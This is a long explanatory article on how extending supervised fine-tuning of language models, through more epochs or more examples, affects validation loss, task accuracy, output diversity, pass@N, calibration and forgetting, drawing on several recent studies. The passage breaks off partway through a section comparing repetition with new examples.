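# How longer supervised fine-tuning changes large language models: overfitting, accidental patterns and internal representations

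## What is supervised fine-tuning, and how can it be extended?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in building a large language model in which developers take a base model and train it further on examples of the responses they want. A base model is a neural network that has been trained on trillions of words of web pages, books and code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains a great deal of information but doesn't consistently answer questions until SFT trains it to. Before SFT, it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions of the same sort, as exam papers in its training text do.

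The data are pairs of a prompt and a response. People write some of the responses, and other language models generate many of the rest. SFT is often the first step after pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers), as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes, but the order varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model family whose developers ran reinforcement learning first and then used SFT to close the gaps found in their tests.

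### The loss and the mask

Training needs a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, that number is the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_before t)

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the response, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t after reading the prompt and the response so far. Take a response of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 2.30. If training lifts all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.32. Published figures usually divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.77 before and 0.11 after, in units called nats.

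During SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens rather than tokens it generated itself. SFT therefore doesn't train it to recover from its own mistakes, except where the example responses happen to contain mistakes and corrections.

Developers "mask" the prompt, so the model reads it as context but its tokens add nothing to the loss. They do this because they want a model that answers questions rather than writes them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in common training software, masking takes one line of code, which sets the label of every prompt token to −100. Terminology varies, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reserves the name SFT for training with the mask and uses "standard fine-tuning" for training on question and answer together.

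Masking prompt tokens is a convention, and there is little evidence that it is the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a fractional weight in the loss. On data with short responses, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 produced better scores on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. A low-to-moderate prompt weight also worked better than none in experiments on five models in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). Reported token counts can include masked tokens. The 47.6 billion training tokens that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists for one SFT run do, so the model trained on fewer.

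### Updates, epochs and three ways to go on longer

Training proceeds in updates. The software takes a batch of examples, averages their loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight in the network the direction that would raise the loss. It then moves every weight a small step the other way. One full pass over the training examples is an epoch, and the total number of updates in a run is its update budget:

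updates = epochs × unique examples ÷ batch size

With 10,000 examples and a batch of 100, one epoch takes 100 updates and three epochs take 300. Other mixtures reach the same 300:

| Unique examples | Updates per epoch | Epochs | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

If the responses are equally long, all four runs use the same amount of compute. The run in the top row uses each example once, while the run in the bottom row uses each one 300 times.

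The same arithmetic applies to real runs. *CUA-SWE* (2026) fine-tuned a model to operate a computer, using 1,801 updates of four examples each. That is 7,204 examples counting repeats, or 4.96 passes over a dataset of roughly 1,450 weighted examples. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, for two epochs, which took 13,466 updates.

A developer can extend a fine-tuning run by adding epochs, which increases both the number of updates and the amount of repetition. Adding unique examples increases only the number of updates. Lengthening the responses adds more terms to each loss without changing the number of updates, provided that batch size is measured in examples. Response length matters most for long chain-of-thought data, where responses contain thousands of tokens of worked reasoning before the answer.

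Differences in response length also make comparisons of loss between datasets unreliable. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four business datasets of 5,000 examples each, which differed by a factor of about twenty in response tokens per example. Models trained on the datasets with more tokens ended at a higher loss and improved less over the base model. O'Neill and colleagues therefore compare datasets by improvement over the base model rather than by absolute loss.

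Training for three epochs instead of one on the same data increases both the repetition and the number of updates. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fixing the number of updates and training on fewer examples for more epochs. They found that repeating examples can work better than adding new ones, as a later section discusses. They tested 200 to 51,200 examples and 1 to 256 epochs, with no run above 51,200 updates.

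Numbers of updates can be compared within a study but hardly at all between studies, because the amount of text per update varies so much. Each update in Kopiczko and colleagues' study used one example of at most 10,000 tokens. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe training NVIDIA's small model Dory on examples packed into sequences of 262,144 tokens, with 128 sequences per update, or about 33.5 million token positions. One of these updates covers more text than 3,000 of Kopiczko and colleagues' updates.

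### How far each update moves the weights

The learning rate, the factor that multiplies each update, can matter more than the number of updates. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, four times, changing only the learning rate. Each run made a single pass through 384,000 prompts in 3,000 updates. The base model averaged 11.1 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems. After training, the average was 11.4 percent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 5.9 at 10⁻⁵, 20.8 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 at 10⁻³. The dip at 10⁻⁵ is odd, and the results come from one model, but they suggest that nearby rates may not predict the effect of an untested one.

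Most recipes also change the learning rate during the run. The rate rises over a short warm-up and then decays, so early updates change the weights much more than late ones. The three-epoch runs in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reach a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁵ after 100 updates and then follow a cosine curve down to a tenth of that. Fishman and colleagues kept the rate constant at 10⁻⁵. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 280 billion tokens at a constant rate, then on 50 billion more as the rate fell to a tenth of that value.

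Learning-rate decay makes it risky to judge the effect of duration from a single run. Suppose the learning rate in the 300-update run above starts at its peak and falls in a straight line to zero. After the first epoch it is still two-thirds of the peak, whereas in a one-epoch run it would have reached zero. A checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from that point is an unfinished three-epoch model and may behave quite differently from a finished one-epoch model. Both Kopiczko and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained each length as a separate run with its own complete schedule.

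Whether learning-rate decay helps depends on the peak learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues repeated some of their one-epoch runs at a constant rate. With a peak well below the best value, the constant rate gave a held-out loss only 0.0175 nats lower, presumably because the decaying runs had changed the weights too little. At the best value, cosine decay gave a lower loss in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045 nats. At three times that value, the constant-rate runs finished between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above their best checkpoints.

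Those runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights, while an addition of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 524,000, or 3 percent as many. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on held-out examples. LoRA's best learning rate was near 10⁻³, about 33 times higher than full fine-tuning's 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a rate that is low for LoRA can be far too high for full fine-tuning.

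### What can get better or worse

Training loss is the loss on the examples the model trains on. With enough epochs it approaches zero, and by itself it is a poor guide to how the model will respond to new prompts. Validation loss is the same calculation on held-out examples of the same kind. It is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the reference responses, so a model that solves a problem correctly in different words can still have a high validation loss.

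A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while some measure on unseen data gets worse, so whether it has overfit depends on the measure. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs and scored each in several ways. Validation loss reached its minimum at about two epochs and then rose. The score for the task itself, which another language model judged, held steady or rose through all eight. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, fell in about half of the configurations. The eight-epoch models therefore overfit by validation loss but not by task score, and whether they overfit by IFEval depends on the dataset.

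Memorization here means near-perfect prediction of the training responses. It is measured by training token accuracy, the share of response tokens that match the model's top prediction. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained the open model Olmo3-7B, this share was 75.7 percent after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 100 percent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, with the same number of updates. Even at 98 percent, a response of 1,000 tokens has about twenty that differ from the model's top prediction. Memorization describes performance on the training set and does not by itself imply that the model has got worse on unseen data.

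Out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks are test tasks that differ in kind from the training examples, such as a test of general knowledge after training on mathematics. How different a task must be to count as OOD is a matter of judgement. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* labels its competition problems OOD, although its training set, OpenThoughts-3, is partly mathematics. Two studies that report "OOD performance" may therefore use test tasks that differ from their training data to quite different degrees.

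All of these terms concern a model's outputs. A representation is the vector of activations inside the model that one layer computes for one token, typically a few thousand numbers. Training can change representations without changing the model's answers, so some researchers measure representations separately.

### How long current recipes run

Kopiczko and colleagues gathered epoch counts from published recipes. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained for two epochs on more than two million examples. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained for two to three epochs on a large curated set, and Meta states only "multiple epochs" for Llama 3. Models trained on small reasoning sets get more epochs. The model s1 was trained for five and LIMO for fifteen, each on about a thousand examples or fewer. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large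 Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite both as evidence that so few examples can be enough.

The number of epochs alone is a poor measure of training length because datasets differ in size. In fifteen epochs over 1,000 examples, a model processes 15,000 examples, counting repeats. In two epochs over the 2,268,468 examples that *Olmo 3* (2025) lists for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it processes about 4.5 million, roughly 300 times as many. Epoch counts also don't reflect prompts that are repeated within a dataset. The Olmo developers kept up to sixteen different responses to the same mathematics prompt, so in two epochs the model could be trained on one prompt 32 times but on each response only twice.

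Developers seldom explain why they chose a particular number of epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues note that such numbers usually appear as details of a recipe, without an ablation (repeating the training with only that choice changed). The Olmo 3 developers compared several learning rates but trained all their models for two epochs "to avoid overfitting". They do not name a measure of overfitting where they give this reason.

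Dory is a partial exception. Fishman and colleagues trained it for nine epochs and published scores from the first and the last. Accuracy rose from 43.1 to 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 60.2 to 75.2 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Scores on the four other benchmarks also rose. The learning rate was constant, so a decay schedule does not confound the comparison. But the nine-epoch model had also received nine times as many updates, and without a run of the same length on fresh examples, we can't tell how much of the gain came from repetition.

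Two other studies had opposite results. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance fell at first and then recovered in one study, while in the other it improved and then declined. Yu and colleagues, who describe both studies, suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference. What changes in a model as fine-tuning continues, and what determines whether the change helps or hurts?

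## Why can validation loss rise while answers keep improving?

Validation loss depends on the probability a model assigns to one reference wording, but any wording that reaches the right answer or satisfies a judge usually gets a good task score. The model can therefore assign less probability to the reference wording without getting worse at the task.

A held-out reference solution might use "thus" where "so" would do equally well. Early in training, the model gives "thus" a probability of 0.40 and "so" a probability of 0.50. After more epochs, it gives "thus" 0.02 and "so" 0.95. The loss on this token has risen from 0.92 to 3.91 nats, but the model's solution is just as good as before. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it writes "so" both times.

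The average over many tokens can rise in the same way, because the loss on a token can't fall below zero but grows without limit as the reference word's probability shrinks. Suppose that at four positions out of five the reference word is the model's top prediction, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The loss falls by 0.64 nats at each of these positions but rises by 3.00 at the fifth, the "thus" position. The average rises by 0.09 nats per token, although the model's top prediction hasn't changed anywhere.

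### How repetition makes a model more certain

At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of token j is

p_j − 1 if j is the token in the training response, and p_j if it isn't.

Training moves against the gradient, so each update raises the training token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. It lowers the score of a good synonym at probability 0.50 far more than that of a nonsense word at 0.001. The updates stop changing the scores only when the training token has all the probability.

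Some training examples use "thus" and others use "so". If new examples keep arriving, their effects on the model roughly cancel, but a model trained repeatedly on the same examples can learn which word each one uses and assign it a probability near 1. The model then tends to be just as confident on new prompts, even though they don't indicate which word the reference answer uses.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a sign of this by comparing a normally fine-tuned model with one trained for much longer. Largely the same tokens had high perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, in nats) in both models, but the values were much higher in the model trained for longer. The extra training had mostly amplified existing disagreements with the reference.

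### InstructGPT and LIMA

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this divergence in InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The researchers fine-tuned for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss began to show overfitting after the first epoch, but more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. The researchers used that score to choose their final checkpoint. They noted that Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021.

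Repeated training on the same responses hurt their reward model's accuracy as well as its loss, probably because a comparison has one right answer, with no alternative wordings. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced many pairs that shared responses. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each response could be used in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update improved both validation loss and validation accuracy.

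The other early observation comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a 65-billion-parameter model of the same name for 15 epochs on only 1,000 examples. During training, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but so did the quality of its responses as graded by ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by hand instead of by perplexity, using 50 development prompts to pick from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

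Both observations were side remarks in papers about other questions. LIMA also lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value during training, so the number of passes over the data was not the only difference between its earlier and later checkpoints.

### The divergence in a controlled sweep

O'Neill and colleagues avoid that confound in their epoch sweep by training each length separately. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The four tasks came from customers of their employer, Baseten, which sells model serving. GPT-5.5 graded 200 held-out cases per task using criteria set with the customer. It assessed how often support replies followed instructions, how often leasing replies avoided critical errors, the quality of markup and writing in documents, and the overlap between security answers and the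 reference findings.

Validation loss rose after about two epochs in every combination of 8B model, method and task. On the harder tasks it rose by 40 to 120 percent, so a minimum of 0.40 nats would become 0.56 to 0.88. The 1.7B model's loss rose even faster. The judged scores showed no matching decline.

O'Neill and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the judged scores improved as validation loss rose. They write that the score "holds or rises through eight epochs" when describing the sweep, but in their conclusion they write that it "does not improve". The measurements are too coarse to settle which is right. With 200 cases, a pass rate of 80 percent has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and a follow-up on larger training sets graded only 50 cases per checkpoint. The data do support the weaker claim that the scores didn't fall as the loss rose.

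O'Neill and colleagues used the same evaluation to produce the training data and to score the fine-tuned models. A model drafted each training response and revised it until an evaluator passed it. Imitating that data more closely should therefore raise the score almost by construction, and any fault the evaluation doesn't cover would go unnoticed. They acknowledge this and use IFEval as an outside check, which a later section discusses. Baseten also has a commercial interest in companies fine-tuning their own models, so an independent replication would be useful.

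In the same study, validation loss was still a good guide for comparing one-epoch runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Runs with lower loss tended to produce answers that were judged better. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ordering the runs from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from best to worst. One-epoch runs probably differ mainly in how well the model has learned the task, whereas a two-epoch and an eight-epoch run differ more in how certain the model has become. If so, loss can be reliable for choosing a learning rate even when it is misleading for choosing the number of epochs.

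### Over-memorization

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which avoids the trouble with the judge. Ruan and colleagues trained mostly on such problems and found the same divergence. They call it over-memorization, meaning that the model has memorized its training data to excess and has high perplexity on test solutions, but its test accuracy stays good. In their main experiments they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B for ten epochs on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a dataset of variations on problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

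High learning rates and long training both cause over-memorization, and a low rate delayed it without preventing it. With LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the model had not memorized its training set after ten epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, perplexity on the GSM8K test set was still fairly low after ten epochs but reached 16 in a twenty-epoch run, with accuracy above 70 percent. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, perplexity fell and then rose within ten epochs.

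The pattern held for training sets of 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and for full fine-tuning as well as four LoRA-type methods. Under full fine-tuning, perplexity began to rise around epoch 3, earlier than with the other methods. Applying LoRA to more weight matrices also raised perplexity.

The effect of model size is less clear. Ruan and colleagues found that perplexity rose most in the largest of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters), whereas O'Neill and colleagues saw the steepest rise in their smallest model. Ruan and colleagues trained all three sizes at the same learning rates, but larger models did best at lower rates, so the shared rates may have suited them less well. The difference in tasks may also explain the disagreement.

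Ruan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on science questions (GPQA), programming (tested on HumanEval) and general instructions. For general instructions, another model compared the responses with a baseline's to produce a win rate corrected for length.

| Epochs | GPQA perplexity | GPQA accuracy (%) | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval accuracy (%) | Instructions perplexity | Instructions win rate (%) |
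|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 5.4 | 1.66 | 37.8 | 4.67 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6 | 1.82 | 47.0 | 2.95 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0 | 2.58 | 50.6 | 6.67 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0 | 4.08 | 50.6 | 21.88 | 10.8 |

The GPQA columns look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence. Guessing would score 25 percent on its four-option questions, and a score at that level has little room to fall. The other two tasks are more convincing. On general instructions, the win rate rose from 7.6 to 11.6 percent while perplexity more than doubled. A later section describes the same divergence in long chain-of-thought training.

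### What a stable accuracy can hide

Ruan and colleagues looked for hidden damage by comparing two checkpoints from one LoRA run, taken after three and ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The later checkpoint's perplexity on GSM8K was about 4.5 times as high, equivalent to 1.5 nats more loss per token, but its accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for the earlier one.

They then added a harmless opening to each problem, such as a sentence promising to work through it step by step. The earlier checkpoint averaged 74.1 percent over four such openings, and the later one averaged 72.4 percent. The later checkpoint scored lower with all four, but the gap is small. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the comparison uses a single training run.

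On six other sets of mathematics and science questions, average accuracy fell from 60.2 to 58.1 percent. Nearly half of that drop comes from one set, the science part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9 to 12.0 percent. Random guessing among its four options would score 25 percent, so both checkpoints were presumably failing to give answers in the expected form. Without this set, the average drop is 1.2 points, and the later checkpoint did better on one of the remaining five. Longer training may harm OOD accuracy, but this experiment shows only a small drop.

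The loss of variety was much larger. Ruan and colleagues scored each model's responses on how many distinct word sequences they contained and how far they differed in meaning. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with LoRA, the word-sequence score fell from 47.7 to 37.7 and the meaning score from 9.1 to 6.6. Gemma-2-9B lost even more variety, with its meaning score falling from 9.2 to 4.5. Mistral-7B's responses also became less varied, and full fine-tuning reduced variety in all three models.

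### Overconfidence and repeated attempts

A drop in variety matters when a system can try a problem many times and check the results, as with code that must pass tests. Suppose the two candidates in the opening example are the numbers 12 and 15 instead of synonyms, and the right answer is 12. Its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.02. A model that always gives its top answer is wrong before and after, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the chance that ten random samples include the right answer drops from 99 percent to 18 percent. The loss rises by the same amount as it did for "thus" and "so", so we can't tell from the rise alone whether the model has harmlessly changed its wording or become more confident in a mistake.

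Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) tracked pass@N while fine-tuning the Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 MATH problems. They trained the model to answer directly, without writing out its working, and tested it on 500 other problems.

| Epochs | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@4k (%) |
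|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Single-attempt accuracy improved with every epoch, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about a third.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@N falls only when the scores are averaged over several problems. On a single problem, if the model gives the right answer with probability p, then pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises whenever p does. Chen and colleagues imagine two models answering two problems. The first gives the right answer to one problem and a wrong answer to the other, each with probability 1, so it scores 50 percent with any number of attempts. The second gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1, so it scores 10 percent with one attempt but about 90 percent with 22. Training that moves a model from the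 second state towards the first raises pass@1 and lowers pass@N for large N.

Their measurements fit this account. The probability the fine-tuned model gave its top answer grew steadily over the four epochs, and only a small fraction of its most confident answers were correct. Easy training problems did the most harm. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest level had begun to lower pass@N on the test set, while training on harder problems still raised it.

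This setting is artificial. A model that answers competition problems without writing out any steps is largely guessing, and many of the answers are small whole numbers, so thousands of varied guesses will include some correct ones. Part of the fall in pass@4k may be a loss of these lucky guesses. But Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with worked solutions, where the three-epoch checkpoint beat the ten-epoch one once the models had three or more attempts. They also had a separate model pick the best of N responses, and tried raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. The ten-epoch checkpoint still did worse, so adding randomness during sampling didn't undo the narrowing.

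Changing the loss tests more directly whether growing certainty hurts performance. Chen and colleagues trained on −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), the negative logarithm of pass@N for each training example. When N is 256, an answer with a probability p of only 0.02 has a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once, so the loss is close to zero and hardly pushes p higher. With this loss, the model's certainty grew much less, and its performance over many attempts improved.

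Ruan and colleagues made a simpler change, multiplying each token's loss by 1 − p so that tokens the model already predicts well count for little. After ten epochs, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy was the same, at 76.4 percent, and average accuracy on the six other sets was 60.9 percent, compared with 58.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Pass@N was now better after ten epochs than after three. The number of epochs hadn't changed, which suggests that much of the harm comes from driving probabilities towards 1 rather than from repetition itself.

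This weighting is a special case of focal loss, an older method from computer vision. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) combined focal loss with a second adjustment that keeps probabilities from becoming too concentrated. In tests on nine models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they report that ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the range of outputs and that their loss function preserved more of that range with little drop in quality. They attribute the narrowing to fine-tuned models neglecting rare patterns in the training data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. Their comparison is about fine-tuning in general, so it supports the claim that fine-tuning narrows outputs, but not the claim that the narrowing grows with longer training.

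Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on GSM8K. In all three repetitions, variety rose under fine-tuning and fell under GRPO. Perhaps a model's own answers are varied enough that training on them doesn't concentrate probability on one outside author's wording. The share of problems solved within 8 or 32 attempts barely reflected the difference, so a stable pass@N doesn't prove that the outputs are still as varied.

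### Which harms a rising loss signals

Poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is one harm that follows almost directly from the probabilities used to compute the loss. If a model's top predictions match the reference as often as before but its loss has risen, it must be giving the reference less probability when its top prediction differs. In Ruan and colleagues' comparison, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.145 at epoch 3 to 0.204 at epoch 10, when the model gave most of its responses a confidence above 0.9. A rising validation loss therefore matters to anyone who uses such a model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust, even if accuracy is stable.

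A widening gap between training and validation loss also weakens privacy. An outsider can try to tell whether a text was in the training set by checking whether the model gives it an unusually low loss, and the gap makes this easier. This method ranked a random training example above a random unseen one 58.5 percent of the time after three epochs and 72.2 percent after ten. Guessing would give 50 percent.

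A rising loss is also a reasonable sign of less varied answers and weaker results over many attempts, at least when the training responses come from people or other models. This link is looser because one model can spread its remaining probability over good alternatives while another with the same loss spreads it over useless ones. For out-of-distribution accuracy and robustness to rewording, the evidence so far is limited to a point or two in one run.

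A rising validation loss is weak evidence that a model is getting worse at the task it was trained on. In mathematics, programming, general instructions and the four customer tasks, single-attempt accuracy and judged quality held steady or improved well after the loss reached its minimum. Developers who care only about those scores would often stop too early if they stopped at the lowest validation loss. Those who plan to sample many answers or rely on the model's confidence have better reason to stop near that point, or to change the loss function.

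## Is it better to add examples or to repeat the same ones?

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model for one pass over 6,400 examples and has enough compute for four times as much training in total. The developer can add 19,200 new examples or make three more passes over the first 6,400. Two 2026 studies of long chain-of-thought data found that models gave better answers after repetition, although statistical learning theory predicts that new examples would help more because each one carries independent information about the task. A third study, with mostly shorter responses, found that new examples gave a lower validation loss.

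### Repetition in pretraining

Developers first faced this choice in pretraining, where good text is limited. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, and they originally treated repeated tokens the same as new ones. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a law in which a repeated token lowers the loss less than a new one, and less still with each further pass. Repeated text helped almost as much as new text for up to about four epochs, after which the benefit fell sharply.

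Four epochs became a widely cited limit, although some developers have trained for longer. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) mention that Microsoft's Phi-4 improved over up to 12 epochs of synthetic data, while SmolLM2, a small open model, levelled off after about ten epochs of mathematics data.

Zuo and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the interval between repeats matters too. They trained a model with 100 million parameters and measured how much lower its loss was on text it had already seen than on new text. Most of that advantage disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. They then repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text to lengthen each pass. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 30 epochs when a pass took 0.85 billion tokens, about 125 at 0.95 billion, and about 175 at 1.6 billion. The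 interval can't be the whole explanation, because adding just 6 percent web text greatly improved accuracy while hardly lengthening the pass. They call these results preliminary.

Repeats come much closer together in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A set of 400 examples with at most 10,000 tokens each has at most 4 million tokens, so the model sees each example again long before it could have forgotten it. If the pretraining results also applied to fine-tuning, repetition should do the most harm when repeats are this close together.

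### Repetition with a fixed number of updates

Kopiczko and colleagues tested repetition at these short intervals. They trained three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on samples from Dolci, the dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Dolci's responses are long worked solutions that other models wrote, covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general conversation. The researchers varied dataset size and epoch count separately, doubling each from one setting to the next, and each dataset contained all the smaller ones. They capped training at 51,200 updates, which allowed 256 epochs on 200 examples but only one epoch on 51,200 examples, leaving 45 combinations.

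The three tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and a set of 198 four-option questions from GPQA. Each AIME edition has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Each model answered every AIME problem 16 times and every GPQA question 4 times, with up to 30,000 tokens per attempt. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, with training token accuracy in brackets. Every run had 51,200 updates.

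| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
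| 64 | 800 | 38.9 (100) | 34.4 (100) | 18.7 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Olmo3-7B scored an average of 17 percent after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 39 percent after 32 epochs on 1,600. Almost all of the gain came within the first 16 epochs. Beyond that, its score stayed level, even when the dataset contained only 400 examples.

The two Qwen models peaked and then declined. Qwen3-8B did best at 16 epochs and had lost 7 points by 128. Qwen3-4B did best at 8 epochs and had lost more than half of its peak score by 128, although it still beat the single-epoch run. Each row also has half as many unique examples as the one above, so we can't tell from these runs whether too much repetition or too little variety caused Qwen3-4B's decline.

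All three models stopped improving at about the point where they had memorized their training responses. Training token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B predicted its training responses almost perfectly, whether it had 200 examples or 3,200. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest adding epochs until token accuracy stops rising. That would be slightly too late for Qwen3-4B, which did best at 96.1 percent token accuracy and had lost 3 points by the time it reached 99.9 percent.

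Validation loss showed the opposite result. Olmo3-7B's loss rose substantially with more epochs, while its probabilities became more concentrated on its top predictions. The previous section explains how loss and accuracy can diverge in this way.

That section also described studies in which longer training reduced the share of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts. Here the share rose at first, from 40.1 percent after one epoch to 73.7 percent after 32 for Olmo3-7B. It probably rose because single-epoch models left most attempts unfinished, so even 16 attempts produced few answers. Once the models finished most attempts, further training may have started to narrow the range of problems they could solve. Between 16 and 32 epochs, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 70.9 to 61.6 percent.

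Kopiczko and colleagues also checked whether repeating examples caused more forgetting than adding new ones. They tested Olmo3-7B on MMLU by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The model didn't have to write anything, so unfinished answers couldn't lower its score. Training for many epochs on 200 examples and training for one epoch on larger sets both lowered accuracy, but repetition lowered it less for the same number of updates. They conclude that repetition is "a strictly better tradeoff", but one model and one test of knowledge are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

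### When do new examples help?

In the same study, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 6,400 or 25,600 updates on mathematics problems with solutions written by a "teacher" model, either Qwen3-8B or the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. With the 8B teacher, one pass over 6,400 examples gave an average accuracy of 10.6 percent. Adding 19,200 new examples raised it to 13.3 percent, while four passes over the original 6,400 raised it to 24.1 percent.

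Adding new examples did help once the model was trained on them for enough epochs. In each row below, the number of examples quadruples while the number of epochs stays fixed, so the number of updates also quadruples.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Accuracy with 8B teacher (%) | Accuracy with 0.6B teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 → 25,600 | 10.6 → 13.3 | 2.2 → 3.8 |
| 2 | 3,200 → 12,800 | 17.3 → 18.5 | 4.8 → 5.4 |
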